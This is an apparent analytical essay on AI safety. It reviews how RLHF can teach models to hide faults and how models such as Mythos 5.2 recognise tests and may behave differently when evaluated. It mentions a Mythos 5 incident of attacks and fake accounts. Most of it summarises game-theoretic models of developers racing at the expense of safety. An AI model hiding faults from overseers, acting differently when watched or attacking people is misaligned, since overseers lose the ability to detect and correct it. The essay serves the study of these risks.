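Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They remove the messages, so the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, similarly fixes some problems and teaches the model to hide the rest. The model doesn't need to be cunning, because training favours problems that raters overlook over ones they notice. Companies often hide problems from themselves,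 and Wentworth thinks this hasn't wiped out humanity because that was hard to do with twentieth-century technology.

Other problems stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but it also made people less intelligent and more aggressive. No laboratory test of the fuel would have shown this, and it took decades of large-scale use to find out. Slow takeoff helps with this kind of problem only if the harm becomes visible while people can still reverse it.

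Wentworth makes a good case for where researchers should work, but it doesn't follow that hidden problems are likely. He also treats trial and error as something that either works or doesn't, whereas a test that finds half of the hidden faults would still be useful. Anthropic's essay reported in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing. This is reassuring about models at the time but weak evidence about hidden faults, since people mostly hear about the ones somebody finds.

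### Models that recognize tests

A model can hide problems without meaning any harm if it behaves better when it thinks it is in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure doesn't measure how often the model acted on the possibility. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses a narrower figure from Anthropic, whose investigators look inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

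These figures have risen while behaviour in tests has improved. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but mentions being tested significantly more often. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in investigations of the July incident.

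How much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test matters more than how often it suspects one, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of that change. Ordinary testing may not be enough to measure it. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 1,700 scenarios, only 68 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. A model that misbehaved in 3% of those 68 would do so about twice, so it would be hard to distinguish from one that never misbehaves.

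Awareness of tests can also make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves only because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the July exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models, and recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model has written that the setting is simulated.

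### How to tell a repair from a disguise

Trial and error has probably helped most with faults that testers can check for even if the model behaves differently during tests, such as weak defences against jailbreaks. The sandbox results probably show a real improvement too, because the fall was so large, but some of the fall could come from models detecting the test. Trial and error has hardly been applied yet to problems that appear only in rare circumstances, in stronger systems or after years of use.

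Developers could check whether they have removed a fault or hidden it by keeping some tests entirely separate from training. Kutasov and colleagues' separate audits exposed the fix that worked only on familiar cases. Developers could also vary how artificial a scenario looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Records of ordinary use are better still, because ordinary use shows fewer signs of being a test, but a search of them finds only what somebody thought to look for.

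Anthropic also suggests testing the safeguards by having one group of researchers deliberately try to build a misaligned model that gets past all of them. If they succeed, the safeguards need work, but failure is only weak evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many ways that they didn't try.

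## Why racing developers move faster and spend less on safety

Shlegeris worries that developers in a race won't learn from weaker systems the way careful experimenters would. Researchers have formally modeled how much care such developers would take if each did what was best for itself. They look for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing only its own choice, even if all of them dislike the result.

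### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that became a journal article in 2016, describe several teams competing to build the first AI. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
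- *c* − *s* is the team's score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding, and at 1 it minds this as much as a disaster.

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Take two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and avoids disaster in 90% of those wins, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.238. Each team still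 wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 50% and each team's expected payoff has halved.

The general result comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Setting *εse*/*μ* equal to *ε*/*n* gives

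*s* = *μ* / (*en*), or 1 if *μ* is at least *en*

Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. Safety rises with *μ*, because when teams differ greatly in ability, cutting corners rarely decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

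| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety level, *s*, depends on its capability lead over the runner-up, *Δ*, and the enmity between them, *e*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's. This is worth doing if its payoff from winning, *s* − *Δ*, is greater than its payoff from letting the leader win, (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to *Δ*/*e* to deter the runner-up. A smaller lead means a higher risk of disaster. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the risk is 90%.

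This may not count against the openness that helps people correct mistakes, because the harmful information in the model is about who is ahead. Developers could tell each other how their systems failed without saying how close they are to the next breakthrough, although a detailed report might reveal both.

Having more teams can occasionally be safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams but 1.3% for five.

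The model doesn't by itself show that competition can substitute for a fast takeoff. It assumes that the first AI will be very powerful and transformative, so coming second is worth little. This assumption is most plausible if takeoff is fast. If several developers advance gradually and customers can switch between them, coming second may still be worth a lot. The model also has teams choose their level of safety only once, so none can notice a failure and become more careful.

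### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

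They also identify a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that firms do this "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race.

This can be rational, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 20. Winning is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. If a firm drops out and a rival builds the same AGI, the firm faces the same risk but gains nothing, which is worth −30. So the firm would rather win, though it would prefer that nobody built AGI. The calculation changes if dropping out makes the rival slow down, or if the firm thinks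 the rival would be more careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about countries. Its model has a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which countries deploy AGI as early as they can even though the expected value is negative. A worse catastrophe widens this region in the model, which suggests that fear alone may not stop a race, at least where each side assumes the other will continue.

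In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving firms more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. UChicago Harris reports that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can pursue both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make AI development less safe in a small market.

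How the number of developers affects risk depends on the model's assumptions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches nearly the opposite result. It assumes that the least restrained developer sets the risk for everyone. A more careful developer then falls behind without making anyone safer, so all of them match the most reckless. But the benefit of taking slightly more risk than the others is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more competitors. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, risk is highest with two developers. A single developer with no rivals is still safer than any number of competitors.

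### Gan's model of a takeoff

These models explain why developers take too much risk, but they don't give a number of months. The economist Li Gan gives one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), with a model that follows AI developers, or labs, from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, into three shares:

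*i* + *x* + *s* = 1

Here *i* goes to serving customers, *x* to capability research and *s* to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and its speed is

change in *F* per month = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *K* is total compute and *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is at that level of capability. Better AI helps with research, so *φ* rises tenfold over the takeoff. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed.

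Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the danger from then on. The danger at any moment is a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't struck already:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × change in *F* per month) × *e*^(−*S*)

The *h* part comes from having a system of a given capability in use, so it adds up with every month spent at that level. The *k* part comes from training a stronger system with unknown properties. A year of safety research at the standard 5% share multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Slowing down therefore lets people reach each level knowing more, but it also exposes them to that level for longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, Gan's labs would do better not to slow down at all.

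A lab wants to survive, to arrive early and to win. Its expected payoff is

chance of no catastrophe × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *Πp*)

*T* is the month in which the lab finishes, and *r* is the discount rate, set at 0.25% a month. *B* is what the lab is worth if it survives, *Π* is an additional commercial prize, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning that prize. With three labs, Gan sets *Π* at three times *B*, so the prize makes up half of the industry's value.

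The value of *p* depends on which lab finishes first and by how much. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *κ* measures how decisive a head start is. With Gan's value of *κ* = 0.075, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three tie.

### The cost to others and the prize for arriving first

Racing labs move faster than they would jointly choose to, for two reasons. First, a lab's research endangers its rivals' future as well as its own, but the lab ignores their loss, which is an externality. Second, a lab that speeds up raises its chance of winning the prize only by lowering its rivals' chances, so the industry gains nothing when all the labs hurry.

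Gan calculates the value of a month, *V*, which is how much total hazard falls when all the labs take one month longer. At racing speed, *V* is about 8.3%. If only one of three labs takes an extra month, it loses 0.25% of its payoff because the money comes later and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win, for a total of 2.75%. The extra month removes only a third of *V*, also about 2.75%, because the other two labs keep to their schedules, so the lab has no reason to slow down further.

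The general condition for a racing lab to accept another month is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A common rule slows everyone together. Nobody's odds change and the labs get the whole benefit, so they accept another month whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25%. Racing labs demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month.

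| Case, with three labs | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed, but labs ignore the cost to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs count the cost to others, but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

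If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91%. But the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap if Gan removes the externality first. The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

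When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest's share of the gap falls to 69% if the contest is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%. The percentage of the risk caused by competition for the prize therefore depends on how dangerous full speed is assumed to be and on the order of removal.

The distinction is useful for policy because, in Gan's terms, liability addresses the externality and prize sharing addresses the contest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive and that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first. Liability is limited, though, because a company can't pay damages after a catastrophe that destroys it and the courts.

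One lab can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If it slows to the speed set by the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability research immediately, because every advance would help all labs equally and none could get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' findings, since their teams learn only how capable their rivals are, whereas Gan's labs share the capability itself. Real labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

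### What happens to the extra months

If each correction takes 12 months, as in the earlier illustration, and people work on one fault at a time, they would complete one correction in 18 months of racing and five in 69 months under the common rule. This looks like a strong case that competition can remove the benefit of slow progress.

But nearly all the extra time comes while the systems are still relatively weak. Racing labs reach the middle of the capability scale after about 15 months and cover the second half in about 3 months. Gan's equations imply that under the common rule they reach the middle after about 64 months and cover the second half in about 5 months. A fixed research share can't hold progress back for long when total compute doubles every six months. In either case, nobody could complete a 12-month cycle in the second half of the scale, where three quarters of the hazard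 lies at full speed.

In Gan's model, the common rule still makes the takeoff much safer because Gan assumes that whatever people learn from weak systems also protects them from strong ones. Yudkowsky denies this, and the evidence from Anthropic's training of Claude is mixed. If the lessons only partly carry over, the common rule would reduce the risk less than Gan calculates, and it would be better to save the delay for the later stages.

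AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) makes a similar complaint about limits that fix research at a constant percentage of compute. These limits add most of their time at low levels of capability, but time is more valuable later, when smarter AIs are available to help. The group would prefer to cap each company's estimated risk, which would let companies advance when it is safe and make them slow down when it isn't. Such a cap requires assessors who can estimate the risk.

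### Spending more on safety without slowing down

A regulator could reduce the risk of catastrophe by making racing labs spend more on safety, but adding a common rule on speed would reduce it much further. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%.

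When research becomes safer, the labs speed up, which cancels part of the safety gain. An extra month of delay now reduces the risk by less, so they accept less delay and raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. Better safety research has the same effect. If it becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach if the labs did not speed up. An agreement to audit safety without limiting speed, like the White House Accord of September 2026, leaves this incentive in place.

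The size of the effect is doubtful, however, because a lab that spends 25% on safety and 75% on research has nothing left for serving customers. Labs in Gan's model can do this because their payoff excludes revenue during the takeoff, but a real company would have to pay its bills. If serving customers limits how much labs can speed up, their acceleration would cancel less of the safety gain.

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines a single regulated lab that takes extra compute for safety from serving customers rather than from research. If the lab does more safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, even though each level of capability arrives on the same date. Safety can therefore improve without more time, as long as someone stops the lab from using the improvement as a reason to speed up.

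### Which numbers are assumptions

The 18 months for racing labs is an input to Gan's model, not a prediction. That figure, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies (three) all come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan calculates the 69 months from these inputs.

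Gan's estimate of how much safety research achieves also depends on that example. The AI Futures Project guessed that regulation based on risk assessments could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to around 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculates how fast people would have to learn to achieve it. If such a pause would leave the risk above about 49%, the calibration fails.

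Gan also assumes that racing labs put exactly half of their compute into capability research, and chooses *κ* to match. Gan therefore attributes to the prize any speed that discounting and the externality don't explain. But labs might also hurry because they think the danger is smaller than 75%, or because each trusts itself with powerful AI more than it trusts its rivals. An independent estimate of *κ* would need evidence such as how many customers a company loses when its model comes out a month late.

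The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because no value of *κ* then makes labs choose a 50% research share. They would go faster than that even with no prize for speed, since a month of delay removes too little danger. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give a median risk of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but lab leaders with similar views could race without caring much about the prize.

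It also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. When the same total danger is spread over less time, each month at a given level is more dangerous, so finishing quickly avoids more danger. If Gan keeps *κ* at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs facing a nine-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research and finish in seven months.

For a takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed, the same *κ* gives a 39-month race with a 66% chance of catastrophe, not much below the 75% for the 18-month version. The difference is small largely because Gan sets the risk at full speed to 75% however long the takeoff lasts, which removes most of the advantage of a slower takeoff before the labs make any choices. The model therefore can't show that a slow race is as dangerous as a fast one, though it can show how racing wastes time that a common rule would use.

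Small changes in the contest greatly affect the results. Halving *κ* lengthens the 18-month race to 29 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling it shortens the race to under 15 months and raises the chance to 81%. With two labs instead of three, takeoff lasts about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. The direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact figures.

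### From model labs to real companies

The models give good reason to expect companies to take more risk than they would if they decided together, even if everyone in charge is sensible and understands the danger. They are much less informative about how large this effect is in any real company.

This account leaves out customers, who are an important influence. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other businesses, and finds that the company can gain from investing in safety even if accidents don't hurt its reputation. Some safety work could therefore pay for itself. This incentive would help most with faults that customers care about, and customers might be satisfied with a model that hides its aims until it can act on them.

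Gan's labs also choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff, so they can't see a frightening failure, change their estimate of the danger and stop. This assumption rules out the response to warning shots that Garfinkel and other optimists expect. Armstrong and colleagues' teams can't respond this way either. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that in such a static race it doesn't matter whether competitors can observe each other or coordinate over time. When rivals can watch and respond to one another, as in that paper and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), some may pace themselves.

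## When rivals hold back without being forced

Developers may be racing even though it isn't in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, and that this is hard to get across because developers are so plainly racing. If she is right, a developer could have reason to slow down even if no regulator forced it to, though much would depend on how its rivals responded.

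Some reasons for waiting are purely commercial. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. A first-mover advantage instead leads firms to deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar.

### A race in which firms can change speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

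There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns

profit = *e*^(*αA* − *βB*)

Here *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* measures how much it loses from its rival's progress. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

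A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed *g*. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides when it is worth waiting.

The results are easiest to follow if the hazard has a constant value, *λ*, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the frontier is at the threshold and a firm considers slowing from full speed to *g*. If both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and avoids the hazard. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress continues to eat into its profits. Comparing these two costs with *λ* gives three regions. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, they are:

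| Speed of safety progress | Only racing is an equilibrium | Both are | Only pacing is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *g* = 0.5 | *λ* below 0.5 | *λ* from 0.5 to 1 | *λ* above 1 |
| *g* = 0.9 | *λ* below 0.1 | *λ* from 0.1 to 0.2 | *λ* above 0.2 |

When the hazard is low, the firms lose more than they gain by slowing down, even if both do it. When it is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. In between, each firm wants to slow down if the other does and race if it doesn't, so the same two firms, with the same beliefs about the danger, could end up both slowing down or both racing.

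In one example from the middle region, two tied firms that pace together do 16% better than two that race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing does about 1.5% worse than if it had kept racing too. The firms can only get the better outcome together, but they don't need a regulator to force them. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic expressed this kind of preference in January 2026, when both favoured a pause that every competitor would join.

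Faster safety progress helps firms hold back because those that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. With a hazard of 0.3, racing is the only equilibrium if *g* is 0.5, but pacing is the only one if *g* is 0.9. Faster safety progress also encourages racing by making it less dangerous, but this effect is weaker under the model's assumptions about how the hazard grows. Patience helps if the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, because the worst danger then comes late in the race and patient firms give it more weight. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect which strategies are equilibria.

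With *g* at 0.5, firms that pace spend twice as long on each step in capability as firms that race, so people working on one fault at a time could make about twice as many corrections at each level.

However, firms have to start holding back before safety is too far behind. Beyond a certain distance above the threshold, tied firms race even under the pacing strategy, because a pause would mean a long wait while the danger remained. A late warning could therefore be less effective than an early one, even if it is more convincing.

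The model also assumes that safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. If racing firms took researchers and computing power away from safety work, *g* would fall, which would make it harder to return to pacing.

### How secrecy undermines pacing

Developers usually have more capable models internally than those they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys the new system. A firm that secretly stops holding back can race for the length of the lag before its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but can't undo the lead the first firm has built.

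In the middle region, pacing therefore holds only if the lag is short enough. With *α*, *β* and *g* as in the first row of the table and a discount rate of 3, the model's formulas give a maximum lag of about 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6, and about 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9. These units don't correspond to months or years, but firms that face the greater hazard can tolerate a lag about seven times as long, because a race would be worse for them. Pacing can't hold at any lag if the hazard is low enough, but can hold at every lag if it is high enough. Racing remains possible at every lag, so openness allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

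Outside evaluators could shorten the lag by working inside companies and reporting on models before release. The paper suggests METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, as an example. The case for this is stronger than the paper's model implies. In that model, systems are harmless until firms deploy them, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

### When faster news makes things worse

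In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh look more closely at how quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped developing AI. They assume that a firm that stops can't start again, and that the danger comes from developing AI further rather than from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of capability. If the news travels slowly enough, they may race until disaster, because a firm that stops falls behind for a long time before its rival learns of the stop and responds.

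Faster news of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Firms could agree to stop at the same moment, without waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Faster news undermines this agreement because firms lose less by racing on until the proof arrives. If news gets faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, since a rival willing to stop will follow soon afterwards.

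In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average monitoring delay is more than about 2.3 units of time, they can still stop together. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3, they always race to disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first is worthwhile and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Such low trust is enough for a joint stop only because the danger is extreme and a joint stop is worth 8.5 times as much as an endless race. Still, the example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could shorten the delay enough to remove one form of cooperation but not enough to make another possible.

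### Why information is dangerous in some races

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams may take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace this result to the assumptions that the slightest performance advantage guarantees winning the race and that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster.

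They replace the first assumption with a contest in which luck also matters. When capabilities are public, teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger when a tiny lead decides everything. As luck comes to matter more, the first effect outweighs the second, and the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Gan's labs also compete in a contest where a tiny lead doesn't decide everything.

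Without the second assumption, races are more dangerous regardless of what the teams know. Losing teams tend to be weaker, and weaker teams skip more safety precautions. Each team also has a reason to rely on the others' caution instead of being careful itself.

The teams in both of these models choose their level of safety only once, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or respond if it speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that knows a rival's capability can also tell whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace. Openness about capabilities is therefore most likely to help when a small lead is worth little and firms can adjust their speed after seeing what others do. Both conditions are easier to meet in a slow takeoff, so if developers know each other's capabilities, competition may be less likely to limit the chances to correct mistakes as a fast takeoff would.

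### Warnings that speed up a rival

A developer that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability also reveals something about its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found such evidence and a competitor deciding whether to bring forward its next investment. Publication gives the competitor reason to be cautious, because it confirms the danger, but also reason to hurry, because it suggests the lab is ahead. If dangerous findings come disproportionately from advanced labs, the competitor will sometimes speed up. Advanced labs lose the most when this happens, so they withhold their findings more often than less advanced ones.

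Rewarding labs for issuing warnings doesn't stop those warnings from provoking a competitor to accelerate. Over part of the model's range, doubling a lab's benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one provokes the competitor, so provoked accelerations quadruple. Adding a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce the chance that each public warning provokes a response.

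Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing", but no one can tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its release schedule because of the announcement.

Labs can still have good reason to issue warnings. If a lab's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would also harm the lab, the warnings it chooses to issue reduce the overall risk, even after counting the competitor's response. But some warning shots may speed labs up instead of slowing them down.

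### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race for money in pairs, as rival companies. In each round a player advanced 1 step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, on top of small payments each round that were higher for unsafe choices. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

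A player whose opponent is careful has a strong incentive to choose unsafe. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always choose safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and has an expected payoff of about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both always choose unsafe at that level of risk, each can expect only about 7 points.

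Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance: that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, and that a person's general willingness to take risks would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90%. The rate was 64.0% at 10% risk, a condition they added after seeing the earlier results.

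They then looked for other patterns. Their fullest regression gives these coefficients, where a positive number means that an unsafe choice was more likely:

| Predictor | Coefficient | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent's last choice was unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead, if both last chose safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player's own last choice was unsafe | 0.466 | 0.011 |
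| Player's first choice was unsafe | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

Players at an average position who had just played safe had about 83% higher odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round if their opponent had just made one. After a round in which both played safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 26% lower for each step ahead.

The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but this is the weaker of the two findings. The coefficient for race position isn't significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice, and it turns positive if the player's own last choice was unsafe. The link with the opponent's behaviour is more robust, but it also shrinks, to 0.282 with a *p*-value of 0.057, in the type of analysis the researchers had registered. That analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and these differences may account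 for part of the larger figure. None of the coefficients establishes causation, because each choice depends on everything both players did before.

The game also leaves out the shared danger that makes pacing worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A reckless winner can lose only their own money, and the loser faces no risk. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that hits everyone. But it gives some evidence that people respond to what a rival has just done, which could sustain either restraint or a race.

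### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high. An evolutionary model of the game predicts a similar pattern, with unsafe play falling from 98.0% at 60% risk to 1.9% at 90%. The human participants played almost the same way at both levels. The opponent's last choice was the best predictor of what people and Sonnet 5 would do next, but it was of little use in predicting GPT-5-nano's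 choices.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. Much stronger models would probably do better, but the seven models' choices alone don't show that they understood the game.

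The models also responded strongly to instructions. Among those tested with a full range of descriptions of the company's executive, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the description changed from very cautious to very willing to take risks. A company that asked such a model how fast to go could get very different advice by changing a sentence in its instructions.

### The least worried firm

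Voluntary pacing can hold in the middle region only if each firm believes the danger makes a joint slowdown worthwhile, expects its rival to slow down too, and can detect a breach in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms agree on how large the danger is, but real developers disagree about this, which could be enough to prevent pacing.

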